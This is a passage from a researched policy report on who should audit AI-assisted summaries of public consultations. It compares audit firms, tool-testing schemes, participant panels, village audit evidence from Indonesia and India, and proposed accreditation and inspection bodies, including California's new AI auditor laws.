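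The strictest audits in these examples all came from smaller firms. There are few examples, though, and those firms' clients may simply have had more problems. Still, a body appointing auditors for consultations should not assume that a famous accounting firm is the safest choice.

If someone challenges a consultation in court, a cautious firm might likewise decline to judge the disputed part of the summary. The firm's contract should require it to give an opinion based on the evidence it has and to list what it couldn't examine.

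### Letting the client define the standard

Holznagel, who read most of the first-round reports, argues more broadly that the large firms let platforms decide what the law meant. EY and Meta agreed in their contract that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Where the act was vague, EY used Meta's definitions. For example, the act requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" way, and Facebook defined this as within 72 hours. An auditor can check whether Facebook met that deadline without judging whether 72 hours is timely.

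The act also requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Campaign groups had complained that this option did not stay switched on in Facebook and Instagram, but EY's audits did not mention this as a problem. In its YouTube audit, EY checked documents and code but said it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn.

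The firms have a partial defence, because the duties are new and there were no settled benchmarks for how well a platform should assess its effect on public debate. An auditor who invents a strict standard may be wrong, and two auditors may invent different ones. Even for a fairly concrete duty about advertising by influencers, DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found that the auditors of eight platforms understood the duty differently and checked it with varying rigour, though all eight platforms passed.

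Consultations also lack benchmarks. Suppose a ministry promises to report every "significant" concern, meaning any raised by at least 10% of participants. An audit firm hired to check that officials applied this definition correctly would pass the summary even if it omitted a demand from 9% of participants to ban a technology. Someone other than the sponsor needs to set such definitions before the firm starts work. This could be the outside body that appoints the firm or the two opposing groups described earlier.

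OpenAI will soon have to pay for yearly audits too. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the stricter duties apply from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The audits will cover OpenAI's duties under the act, and nothing suggests that those duties include reporting fairly what the public told it about the Model Spec.

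### Testing the tool that writes the summary

Some commercial services come closer to what a consultation needs. In October 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes standards and sells testing, launched a scheme for testing applications built on language models. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* lists summarisation tools among the applications covered. BSI can check whether an application's answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of abusive language, and can measure the quality of its summaries.

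BSI tests the finished application with the customer's own data and prompts, not just the underlying model. This would suit a tool like Consult, where the steps for merging and rewording topics matter as well as the model. A ministry could use the results to choose between tools before it consults the public.

But a tool can get its facts right and still be unfair to participants. Suppose 1,000 people reply to a consultation and 100 of them want to ban chatbots from schools. A summary could describe the views of the other 900 accurately and leave out those 100 people. A test of "summarisation quality" might catch this if it measures coverage, but Biometric Update doesn't explain what BSI counts as quality.

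A test of the tool also cannot show whether officials deleted themes afterwards or picked the most convenient of several drafts. BSI gives its results to its customer, and an auditor of a consultation would have to make sure that the public received them too.

### Checking the summary against the replies

The Consultation Institute, a British organisation that trains and advises public bodies, focuses more on what people wrote. Its *AI and Code Framing* recommends that officials be able to trace any claim in a report to particular submissions. If the report states that 78% of people want more green space, an auditor should be able to see who those people were and which official checked the theme. The sponsor should also record the model's version and settings and keep its raw outputs.

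The guidance also recommends that people check a random 10% of the model's categorisations and look more closely at controversial topics and surprising results. Before using a tool, officials should compare its summaries of replies from non-native speakers with summaries by bilingual reviewers, and test whether it handles slang as well as formal English. These checks might have caught the effect of writing style that Mahajan suspected in Canada.

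The 10% rule is less reliable in small consultations. Among 3,000 replies, it gives about a 96% chance of catching an objection that 1% of people raised. Among 500, the chance falls to 41%, but an auditor could read all of them instead.

The institute's checks test fidelity to the replies, while BSI's scheme, as described, mainly tests accuracy. Neither includes asking participants whether they recognise their views in the summary. The institute expects the sponsor's own staff to do most of the checking, so its list is good advice for an internal check, though a third-party auditor could also use it.

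British public bodies have a legal reason to take the advice. Under the Gunning principles, which courts use to judge whether a consultation was fair, decision-makers must conscientiously consider what people said. The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis* argues that a minister can't have done so if the summary omitted or distorted the replies. A participant could then challenge the decision in court. But no court had yet ruled on an AI-assisted consultation when the institute published *Can AI Transform Public Consultation Without Losing Trust?*, and the model might no longer exist by the time a case came up. The principles also wouldn't help someone who objected to a company's account of its own consultation.

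### What else the firm sells

The Consultation Institute sells training, coaching and an "independent review" of a consultation's legal, political and reputational risks. Coaching the officials who ran a consultation would disqualify the institute from auditing it. A review meant to help a sponsor avoid a lawsuit also has a different purpose from one meant to show participants whether the sponsor misrepresented them.

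Large firms can have more conflicts of this kind, for example if they advise a ministry on AI policy or hope to win its next technology contract. Anthropic is already funding Accenture to do safety evaluations, so Accenture could hardly convince a sceptical participant that it was auditing Anthropic's next public consultation independently, even if a separate team did the audit.

Europe's limits on the other services an audit firm can provide are a useful starting point. For consultations, they should cover analysis of the replies, design of the questions and any AI work for the sponsor or the model supplier. Banning this work for a short period after the audit would also help, because a firm can be influenced by a contract it hopes to get. These limits would exclude some of the most experienced firms, and the body that appoints auditors would have to decide whether enough good ones remained.

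A firm's size and procedures don't guarantee careful work. In 2025, Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government a partial refund for a report that contained AI-generated errors. The report was consulting work, not an audit, and one case is weak evidence of how often such errors occur. But it shows that a large firm can fail to check a model's output before delivering it, a mistake that auditors of AI-mediated consultations have to catch in others' work. The same year, the British audit regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X.

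Deloitte's client could at least get some money back, unlike a ministry relying on a volunteer's audit. But a refund doesn't help participants if the decision has already gone against them. The contract should make the firm disclose any use of AI in its own audit, name the person responsible for checking it, and publish a correction if the audit turns out to be wrong.

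## Could participants elect a panel to audit how their views were used?

A participant panel is a group, drawn from or elected by the people consulted, that checks how the sponsor used their views. It would answer to those people, unlike audit firms, evaluators and government bodies, which all answer to somebody else.

Canada's ministry, Anthropic and OpenAI did not ask participants to elect or approve an auditor. The case for a panel therefore depends on argument and on evidence from other settings, mostly attempts to stop theft from public works in Indonesia and India. A British exercise is more relevant because it asked members of the public to assess Consult, though on a different question.

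### What only a participant can say

Suppose a participant wrote that primary schools should ban chatbots, and the summary mentions "concerns about age-appropriate use". Experts could argue about whether that is a fair paraphrase, but the participant can say that it isn't what she meant. Her answer matters even more when a model extrapolates her views, since nothing else can show whether it predicted them correctly. Fish and colleagues relied on this kind of evidence when they asked people to rate the statements their method had assigned to them.

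A participant can judge only how a summary presents her own view. She doesn't know whether 50 other people agreed with her or 5,000, so she may approve a summary that gives her objection half a sentence and the opposite view three paragraphs. People who disagree with each other may also approve the same vague wording. And if her side lost, she may complain that the summary misrepresents her when it only reports that she was outnumbered.

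A participant may also have changed her mind since she replied. It would help to show her the original reply first and ask whether the summary describes that reply, rather than her current view. A prediction of her views has no original reply to check it against, so one she now calls wrong may have been right a month earlier.

Participants can't speak for people the sponsor never asked, or for those who refused to take part, such as the people who boycotted Canada's consultation. Few participants could interpret a log of prompts or tell whether another version of the model would have sorted the replies differently. A panel therefore needs an expert and has to rely on what the expert tells it.

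### Lottery, election or appointment

A lottery is the simplest way to fill a panel. If a group makes up 4% of participants, each seat has a 96% chance of going to somebody else, so the chance that a panel of 25 includes nobody from the group is 0.96 to the power 25, or 36%. For a panel of 144, that chance is 0.3%.

| Group's share of participants | Chance that 25 people include none of them | Chance that 144 people include none of them |
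|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 24% |
| 4% | 36% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 7% | almost zero |

The organisers could reduce the risk by drawing some seats from supporters of a proposal and some from opponents. They should sort people by their answers to multiple-choice questions rather than by the themes the model found. Otherwise, a group the model overlooked in the summary could be overlooked again in the draw.

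Refusals are a bigger problem. If members of the 4% group distrust the sponsor and agree to serve half as often as everyone else, they make up only about 2% of the people willing to serve. The chance that a panel of 25 includes none of them rises to 60%.

An election lets participants choose people they trust, and somebody who wants the job may work harder at it than somebody chosen by lot. But whether small groups win seats depends on the voting rules. If each person has 25 votes and the 25 candidates with the most votes win, a slate of 25 backed by 60% of voters takes every seat, and a group making up 4% of voters gets none. Under a proportional system such as the single transferable vote, a group with more than 1/26 of the votes (about 3.8%) is sure of one of the 25 seats if its members rank the same candidates first, so the 4% group would just qualify. However, its members would have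 to know that they are a group, and people who each filled in a web form at home have probably never met.

Low turnout helps groups that are already organised. Suppose 300 of 10,000 participants belong to a trade association. If all 300 vote but only 5% of the other 9,700 do, the association's members cast 300 of the 785 votes, or 38%. Under the winner-takes-all rule they would probably win every seat, because a rival candidate would need more than 300 of the other 485 voters. If turnout among the others drops to 3%, the association's members have an outright majority.

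Proportional voting limits the association's influence, but 38% of the votes still wins it nine or ten seats. A lottery among volunteers gives much the same result, since the association's members would make up 38% of them. So random selection is safer than an election only if most of the people drawn agree to serve. The organisers would have to pay them properly and follow up with those who don't reply.

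Appointment can guarantee seats for people a lottery might miss, such as French speakers in Canada. But whoever appoints members also decides which groups count, and a sponsor with that power could fill the panel with sympathisers. It would be safer to fill most seats by lottery and have an outside body add a few members and publish its reasons.

### How 144 people judged Consult

Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025) describes the British exercise. In May and June 2025, 144 people met in 18 groups, half of them online and half in London, Manchester or Newcastle. Each session lasted about three and a half hours. Participants watched short videos about AI, public consultations and Consult. They also answered polls and discussed the tool with a facilitator. Nesta paid them £70 or £90 each.

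A recruitment agency chose 144 people to be "broadly reflective" of the UK population, but a quarter came from the North East, where only about 4% of the population lives, and 3% came from Scotland. They were split into 18 discussion groups of about eight, so each group had a 72% chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 4% of the population. The 144 participants almost certainly included some members of any such minority, but about 13 of the 18 groups would have had none.

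Participants voted by giving ratings rather than a yes or no. According to Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses*, 60% felt positive about public services using Consult and 18% felt negative. They were less sure about the risks: 42% were comfortable with them and 34% were not. More than three-quarters worried that somebody could manipulate the model, even after hearing how the developers planned to prevent it.

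Participants then chose up to three safeguards. Human oversight was the most popular, at 85%, and more than half chose clear records of why officials accepted or rejected a theme. Participants wanted officials to check more replies when the decision was more serious, and many were surprised that none of this was already compulsory. Nesta used these answers to write advice for the departments that use Consult. It also listed changes that would require a new assessment, such as no longer having people approve the themes. The Incubator for AI, which built the tool, accepted the recommendations and promised to test for manipulation, but the promise is not binding.

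Nesta set out to measure whether the public finds Consult acceptable, and a department can learn that from these results, but not whether a particular summary is faithful. The participants had not written the replies, and Nesta did not ask them to compare a summary with the replies behind it. They worried that Consult would misread slang and sarcasm, but they had no way to check. A person could reasonably approve of Consult after such a session and then discover that it had misread her own reply to the next consultation.

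### Who briefed the public?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the project and had no obvious reason to want a favourable verdict on a government tool. The project's ties to the tool's developer, the Incubator, are more awkward. The Incubator collaborated on the trial, and one of its staff sat on the project's advisory group. The group also included someone from Beam, which makes the next tool Nesta planned to assess.

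The briefing deserves the closest look, because most participants knew little about consultations beforehand. An independent expert assessed the risks, but worked from information the developer supplied. Nesta turned the assessment into video scripts, which the developer and others reviewed "for accuracy and balance". A developer can usefully correct factual mistakes, but an auditor shouldn't let the organisation it audits judge whether the scripts are balanced.

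Nesta overstated some of Consult's benefits. It claimed that Consult makes sure "every single response is captured and categorised" and that it reduces human bias. Consult does assign every reply to a category, but in the Scottish trial it seldom identified replies that fitted none of its themes.

During the session, the share of people who trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45%, a net change of about 16 people. Nesta presents this as a benefit of the process, and people may have learned something reassuring. But if auditors came to trust a sponsor more after an afternoon of watching videos it had checked, that would look rather like capture. Participants still worried about manipulation, which suggests that the videos had not completely won them over.

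Nesta also used AI to help find themes in the discussions, so AI partly shaped its account of what people think about AI-mediated consultation. Nesta published its plan in advance, which makes its choices easier to check.

### Village roads in Indonesia

Nesta's participants gave opinions and had no wrongdoing to uncover. The best evidence on whether ordinary people catch faults comes from a field experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared government audits with efforts to involve more villagers in checking the accounts.

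Each village already elected the team that bought the materials and hired the workers, and the team had to explain its spending at three open meetings. But usually only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, and most of them belonged to the village elite.

Olken told randomly selected villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Separately, he randomly chose some villages to receive 300 or 500 invitations to the accountability meetings. Others got the invitations with an anonymous comment form, and someone read out a summary of the comments at each meeting.

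To measure theft, engineers dug holes in the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had really used. They also surveyed local prices and asked workers about their pay. The gap between that estimate and the village's accounts was the missing money. (Olken built four short test roads to find out how much material goes missing honestly.)

In villages that were not guaranteed an audit, 27.7% of road spending was missing. Guaranteed audits cut this by about eight percentage points. With invitations and comment forms, the missing share was 1.5 to three points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

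Olken found two main reasons. The first was free-riding, in which people leave a shared task to others. Invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 22 points, because workers came to the meetings and fought for their own pay. They made no difference to missing materials, which accounted for most of the cost. Villagers seem to have known more about the materials than about the wages, so they probably lacked motive rather than knowledge. Each person gains only a little from a good road, so few will challenge the village head over missing materials.

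The second reason was that village elites controlled who took part. Comment forms handed out by neighbourhood heads had no effect on theft and came back with kinder comments, whereas sending the same forms home with schoolchildren reduced missing spending by five to nine points.

Both findings apply to a consultation, though comparing opinions with gravel requires caution. A participant will probably check whether the summary includes her own view, as the workers checked their wages. She is less likely to volunteer to check whether the whole summary is balanced. The sponsor should not be involved in inviting the panel, because it may choose people who already like the result.

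Even in villages that knew the auditors were coming, about a fifth of spending was still missing, and officials gave more project jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors didn't examine. Most of the auditors' findings concerned missing receipts and improper procedures. The audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years, so their effect seems to have depended on voters punishing what the auditors found.

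### Does an expert make people stop looking?

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's data and reached a more hopeful conclusion about monitoring by ordinary people. Where no audit was planned, they estimate that invitations and comment forms reduced missing spending by eight to ten percentage points, about as much as an audit did, at roughly a third of the cost. Where an audit was planned, the invitations and forms had almost no effect. Villagers who expected an audit were less likely to attend the meetings, speak up or demand action, perhaps because they thought their own contribution no longer mattered.

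This is a working paper that pools two treatments Olken had kept apart, and it has few villages in each combination. Gonzalez and colleagues also can't say whether audits become less effective when villagers are active, because the auditors came regardless of what the villagers did. But if they are right, a panel simply added to an expert audit could leave the work to the expert.

India's "social audits" combine the two on a much larger scale. A national scheme guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year, and the law requires that villagers be able to check how officials spend the money. In the state of Andhra Pradesh, trained auditors recruited local people who used the scheme and spent two days teaching them how to check it. Over about a week, teams visited the workers named on the payrolls and inspected the building sites. Officials then had to answer the findings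 at a public hearing.

*Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery* (Afridi and Iversen, 2014) followed 300 village councils in Andhra Pradesh through up to three rounds of audits. The audits were good at finding irregularities, but repeating them did not reduce the number. The amount lost in each wage-related case fell modestly, while irregularities over materials, which are harder to spot, increased. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and auditors who get better at their work will also find more irregularities. Afridi and Iversen mainly blame weak follow-up, since the state had no effective way to act on the audit findings until 2010.

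A later trial in a poorer state had a stronger but more troubling result. Troyer Moore and Pande (2024), in *Accountability at a Cost*, report that audits by women from village self-help groups reduced corruption in two schemes. Kickbacks to local leaders fell by 28% in the housing scheme, but the share of people who got any work from the public works scheme fell by more than half. Officials may have become less willing to provide work, or the findings may have discouraged people from asking for it, according to *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2021), which apparently describes the same trial in Bihar.

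A consultation's sponsor could react the same way. A ministry that expects a panel to examine every summary of free-text replies may ask only multiple-choice questions next time, or not consult at all. An audit that counted only errors would record either change as an improvement.

In Bihar the auditors had to come from outside the village they audited, which protected them from their neighbours but meant they were checking other people's wages. The body behind the auditors also needs protection. *Citizen Oversight and India's Right to Work Program* reports that most local governments were too weak to support social audits or were controlled by vested interests. Only two states had set up audit units with enough autonomy to resist those interests.

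### A panel that hires its own expert

A workable design would give participants the parts of the audit that the expert can't do. The sponsor would ask on the reply form for permission to contact people again. After the consultation closes, an outside body would draw 25 people at random from those who agreed, entering each person once however many replies they sent, and pay those who serve. If participants insist on an election, it should be proportional, and the organisers should set a minimum turnout and switch to a lottery if it isn't met.

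The panel would choose the technical auditor, much as investors did in Mayhew and Pike's experiment. The choice should need the support of perhaps 18 of the 25 members, so that a bare majority can't pick an ally. The panel would then decide what to ask before any member sees the official summary. It might rule that leaving out a demand made by 5% of participants is a serious omission. Any five members should be able to add a question that the others would rather skip.

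The panel's 25 members are too few to test the summary on themselves alone, so they would also ask about 300 other participants, chosen at random, to check it. A sample that size would include, on average, 12 people from a group that makes up 4% of participants, and would have a 95% chance of including at least one person from a group that makes up 1%. Each person would reread their own reply, pick the sentence in the summary that comes closest to it, and say whether that sentence gets their position right. Some should see a rival summary, written by the auditor from a sample of replies, without knowing which summary is official. If 80% accept the official summary and 95% accept the rival, the sponsor can't attribute the lower rate to participants being hard to please.

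To check a model's prediction of people's views, the panel should ask them the question before showing them the model's answer, so that the answer doesn't sway them. If the model predicted the views of people who never took part, the panel should also question a sample of those people.

Meanwhile, the auditor would examine the logs and discarded drafts and rerun the analysis. The computing needn't cost much. The Incubator told Nesta that OpenAI's charges for one recent consultation came to less than £240. Paying participants for their time costs more, but not a great deal by government standards. Nesta would have paid its 144 participants about £11,500 if the online and in-person groups were the same size.

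The panel should finish its recheck before the auditor reports, so that members can't just wait for the expert's findings. The auditor should explain the technical findings without the sponsor editing the explanation, and members who doubt it should have money to consult someone else. The sponsor would have to reply publicly to the panel's report by a fixed date. Andhra Pradesh lacked an effective equivalent of this requirement for years.

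Any single member should be able to publish a dissent alongside the report. Requiring two or three signatures might filter out cranks, but it could also block dissent from small groups. A group that makes up 4% of participants can expect only one seat on a panel of 25, and that member may have nobody to sign with her.

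## Who should accredit and inspect the auditors?

A panel of 25 participants that hires its own expert has to judge whether the expert is competent and independent, and most members will have little information to base that on. Ministers and journalists have the same problem. An outside body could accredit auditors in advance or inspect their work afterwards. None appears to do this for AI-mediated consultations, so the evidence in this section comes from other fields, and the laws it covers were written for other kinds of AI audit.

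Such a body would first have to decide who counts as an auditor. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents about audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. Canada's consultation, with its four models and human reviewers, would be such a system. Only 45% of the documents use the word "auditor", and most of those don't describe the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. In about two-thirds, several people share the work, but it is usually unclear who leads it or is accountable for the result. In 47%, the system's own developers take part in the audit.

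Most of the documents propose a method rather than apply one, which may explain some of the vagueness. The search for them ended in November 2024. Still, if a panel, a technical expert and an audit firm all contribute to the audit of a consultation, one of them has to sign it so that someone has a credential to lose.

### Four ways to vouch for an auditor

Certification is for individuals, who usually have to pass a course or an exam. Accreditation is for organisations that meet a set standard. A licence is a legal permission, and working without one is an offence or at least a breach of the rules. In an inspection, somebody reopens a finished audit and checks how the auditor reached its verdict.

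| Check | What it can reveal about independence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying a person | Whether she knows the rules on conflicts of interest | Whether she follows them when a client is unhappy |
| Accrediting an organisation | Reliance on one client, or a sideline in selling it other services | Pressure during a particular audit |
| Licensing by law | The same conflicts, with the power to ban an auditor that has them | Anything after the licence is granted, unless somebody reports it |
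| Inspecting finished audits | Evidence the auditor ignored, or a finding that disappeared from a later draft | Pressure that left no trace, and audits that nobody reopened |

The first three mostly examine the auditor before the work begins. They should catch an auditor that sold the sponsor its software, but not one that gives in to the sponsor in the final week. Gujarat's old pollution audits show how little these checks can achieve alone. The regulator recertified auditors and could strike off dishonest ones, but false readings were still common. The reform that worked included backchecks, a form of inspection, but it also changed who chose and paid the auditors.

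Auditors have to interpret opinions, and inspection can also help show whether they do so with a slant. One disagreement between an auditor and a second reader proves nothing, but many disagreements can show a pattern. Suppose second readers recheck several of an auditor's consultations and disagree with the auditor about 40 replies, and the auditor's reading suits the sponsor in 32 of them. If honest mistakes fall equally on both sides, a split at least this favourable to the sponsor would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The second readers might be the slanted ones, so the inspector should use several with different views. An exam or a list of shareholdings could not reveal such a pattern, and the auditor may be unaware of it.

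### What inspectors of company audits find

The best-known inspectorate is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the Enron scandal. It oversees the auditors of publicly traded companies, so it has no authority over audits of consultations. Brundage and colleagues use it as their main model for AI because it exists to oversee the quality of financial audits.

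The high deficiency rate in its record and the very accurate audit opinions that Doxey and colleagues described can both be real if a deficiency often means that the auditor did too little work to support an opinion, since that opinion may still be right. An inspector of consultation audits should therefore report separate figures for insufficient work and wrong verdicts, because a participant whose objection went missing cares mainly about the latter.

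A deficiency rate also depends on which audits the inspectors choose. Suppose 20% of all audits are deficient. If inspectors pick half their sample at random and half from audits they suspect, and 70% of the suspect ones are deficient, they will report a rate of 45%. Targeting suspect audits is sensible because it finds more bad work for the same effort, but the inspectors should publish the rate for the random half separately. Otherwise, when the rate rises, the public can't tell whether auditors are getting worse or inspectors are getting better at choosing.

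With only a few AI-mediated consultations a year, an inspector could re-examine every audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor with the same access redo an audit. This would be expensive for an audit of a whole AI company but fairly cheap for an audit of a consultation. The second auditor could read a fresh sample of a few hundred replies before seeing the first auditor's verdict.

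### An inspectorate for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a private non-profit with public powers. It could fine auditors, withdraw their accreditation or refer serious cases for enforcement, but its standards would need a government's final approval. Because it would be private, it could pay staff more than a government department could, which would help it compete for them with the firms it inspects.

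To keep those firms and their clients from taking it over, the proposal calls for "significant representation" on its board from outside both the AI and the auditing industries, but doesn't give a number. If outsiders hold four of nine seats, the two industries can outvote them whenever they agree, and they would often agree that inspections should be less frequent. Outsiders need a majority of the votes, at least on decisions about inspections and penalties.

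The proposal would also let several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single one could capture the body. This is a good protection when the audited organisation is an AI company. But the sponsor of a consultation is often a government, which would then help choose the people who inspect its auditor. The simplest fix is for that government's appointees to recuse themselves from cases about its consultations.

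Many of the people behind the proposal have an interest in it. Brundage's own organisation campaigns for AI audits, and contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce work for evaluators that might seek accreditation. The paper notes that being an author doesn't mean endorsing every claim. Established evaluators might write entry requirements that suit themselves, though a shared interest in more auditing doesn't make the design wrong.

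Accreditation would be tiered. All auditors would need a basic grounding in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could add endorsements in areas such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. None of the suggested endorsements covers survey methods or the analysis of free-text replies, so an auditor with all of them could still miss that a summary had changed "ban it" to "concerns about regulation".

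A consultation endorsement could include a practical test. The examiner would give each candidate ten summaries with the replies they were based on. Five summaries would have a planted omission and five would be fair. The examiner should count both missed omissions and objections to fair summaries, because a candidate who objected to everything would catch all five omissions. The test would measure competence but not independence, since candidates would have no real sponsor to please.

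### How quickly should the standards change?

Inspectors need standards to judge auditors against. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, distinguish standards for AI systems from standards for auditing them, and argue for a permanent board to maintain the auditing standards. They think industry-led standards lack credibility, and that a fixed standard soon becomes useless because the systems change so fast. For example, ChatGPT acquired new underlying models and began handling images within a year.

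According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce objected to a proposed seven-member state commission on AI standards, arguing that no seven people could know enough about every field that uses AI. It preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years.

Consultations may avoid the worst of this dispute because their obligations to participants probably won't change, even as the models do. For example, a rule that a summary must report any objection from at least 5% of participants would have made sense before language models existed and should still make sense in ten years. The board could leave such rules alone and revise only the methods for checking them.

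It should keep some of those methods secret until the sponsor has published its summary. Brundage and colleagues warn that people who know how they will be measured tend to optimize for the measure. If a ministry knew that its auditor would use Mahajan's coverage score, it could pack the summary with phrases that score well. The 5% rule can be public, because a ministry can satisfy it only by reporting the objections.

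### What California's new laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 has the state designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. By July, the Illinois legislature had passed the bill and the governor had signalled that he would sign it.

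| Law | Independence rules | Could it cover the audit of a consultation? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | The audited company can pay market rates, but can't tie payment to the result or control the conclusions | A designated organisation could do one, but the designation concerns AI risks |
| AB 1405 | No interests likely to impair judgment, no auditing one's own work, and no job talks with the audited company during the audit | Only if state law required controls on the model that the sponsor used |
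| SB 315 | The audit report must list conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor manages them | No, it concerns developers' plans for catastrophic risks |

The final text of SB 813, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require anyone to hire one of these organisations. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria, and it must "consider" whether an applicant is independent. The working groups that advise it must include AI safety experts and engineers from rival AI companies. The agency consults consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate". The bill therefore guarantees a place in discussing the rules to companies whose systems may be audited, but not to the public.

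The agency is also part of the state government and includes the Department of Technology. If a state department used a language model to summarise a consultation, the auditor's designation would depend on an agency of the same government. An earlier version of the bill would have given the job to the seven-member commission, which is not in the final law. Encode, an advocacy group, had wanted the legislature to appoint some of the commission's members so that no branch of government had undue influence, and the bill's author had agreed to two such seats.

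AB 1405 has tougher rules on conflicts of interest. It bans self-review outright, which would exclude the Collective Intelligence Project from auditing a consultation it had helped to run. An auditor also can't assign someone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company on the matter under review. But legislators weakened a useful rule before passing the bill. Earlier versions, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces beside the final one, barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars this only during the audit, so an auditor can take a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

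Registration, compulsory from January 2029, proves little about an auditor's competence. An auditor receives a registration number after supplying its contact details, a short description of its services and an account of the standards it applies. The agency must publish a statement that registration isn't an endorsement, but auditors must also include the number in their advertisements, where a participant could easily mistake it for an endorsement.

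Neither law provides for routine inspection of finished audits. Under AB 1405, the agency can investigate when it receives a complaint, as New York City's department did with hiring tools, to little effect. An outsider would struggle to make a good complaint, because the law requires the auditor to give its report to the audited company and not to the public. The auditor's employees are better placed to complain, and the law protects them if they report misconduct. Auditors must also keep their evidence for ten years, so an investigator would at least have evidence to examine.

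Accountants who follow their profession's own code count as meeting the independence rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicate rules, but an accountant and another auditor could face different investigators and penalties for the same conduct.

The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, comes closer to real inspection. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license verification organisations, set rules on their conflicts of interest, and review the results of their audits. Large developers would have to hire one of these organisations twice a year. The center is also industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, which would make strict inspection awkward.

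Newsom has also asked a group of experts to report in November 2026. Jefferson Public Radio reports that they will advise on whether the most powerful AI developers should have to host embedded evaluators, and whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit. If those standards cover how an auditor chooses evidence and who can edit its report, the rules would be easy to borrow for audits of consultations.

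### Would licensed verifiers compete to be lenient?

SB 813's sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit whose chief executive, Andrew Freedman, favours licensed verifiers. Scholl, who opposes the idea, summarises it as follows. The government decides what counts as safe and licenses private organisations to check. AI developers that choose to take part gain some protection from lawsuits. The verifiers compete to find better ways of measuring safety, and can lose their licences if they fail to uphold the government's standards. Freedman hopes this system would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics.

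A ministry that wants a convenient result from a consultation shouldn't also decide whether the consultation's summary is fair. A private verifier with a secure licence might be harder to pressure than a safety institute inside the ministry.

Scholl expects verifiers to compete on speed and cost instead, each applying only the minimum rules. He points out that the credit-rating agencies had government certification too. Any penalty for lax ratings was years away and never large enough to threaten an agency's survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost business at once. He also doubts that customers would insist on strict verifiers, because much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on other people.

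The final version of SB 813 weakens both sides' arguments. An early version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. Under the law as signed, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Developers therefore have less to gain from a lenient verifier, but also less reason to hire any verifier. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

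On consultations, Scholl has the stronger argument. An unsafe AI system may eventually cause an accident that exposes its verifier, but a slanted summary won't, and the people it leaves out may never learn how many others agreed with them. The threat of losing a licence therefore does little to deter auditors unless somebody inspects their work. Suppose an inspector reopens one audit in 20 and recognises a lenient one half the time. An auditor that approves two bad summaries a year would have about a 5% chance of being caught each year. If the inspector reopened every audit, the chance would be 75%.

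Assigning auditors at random would remove the reward for leniency. Scholl's objection that it also removes the incentive to innovate is weaker here, because academics developed much of the method for auditing consultations without competing for clients. A licence could then serve only to keep incompetent auditors out of the draw.

### Who would be shut out?

Accreditation costs money, and large firms can spread the cost over many clients. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of running an earlier version of the register at $5–10 million a year. The final law lets the state set registration fees as high as the reasonable cost of running the register. If fees had to raise $5 million from 100 auditors, each would pay $50,000. With 1,000 auditors, the fee would be $5,000, which might still be too much for a university team that does one audit a year.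 The legislature could subsidise the register, or the agency could perhaps charge small auditors less.

Rules meant to protect independence can have the same effect. In other fields, an auditor typically counts as dependent on a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these limits would work for advanced AI, where there are few clients. The problem is worse for consultations. A community group with an income of $100,000 that charges a ministry $20,000 for an audit would exceed both limits, while a global accounting firm would stay well below them, even if it hoped to sell the same ministry a $10 million computer system. A pooled fund would solve this, because the group's client would be the pool.

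Lawsuits are another barrier. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors usually have far less money than AI developers and may turn down the riskiest work because one legal claim could cost much more than the fee. They recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. If only accredited auditors received that protection, an unaccredited non-profit in AlgorithmWatch's position would still face the same legal risk.

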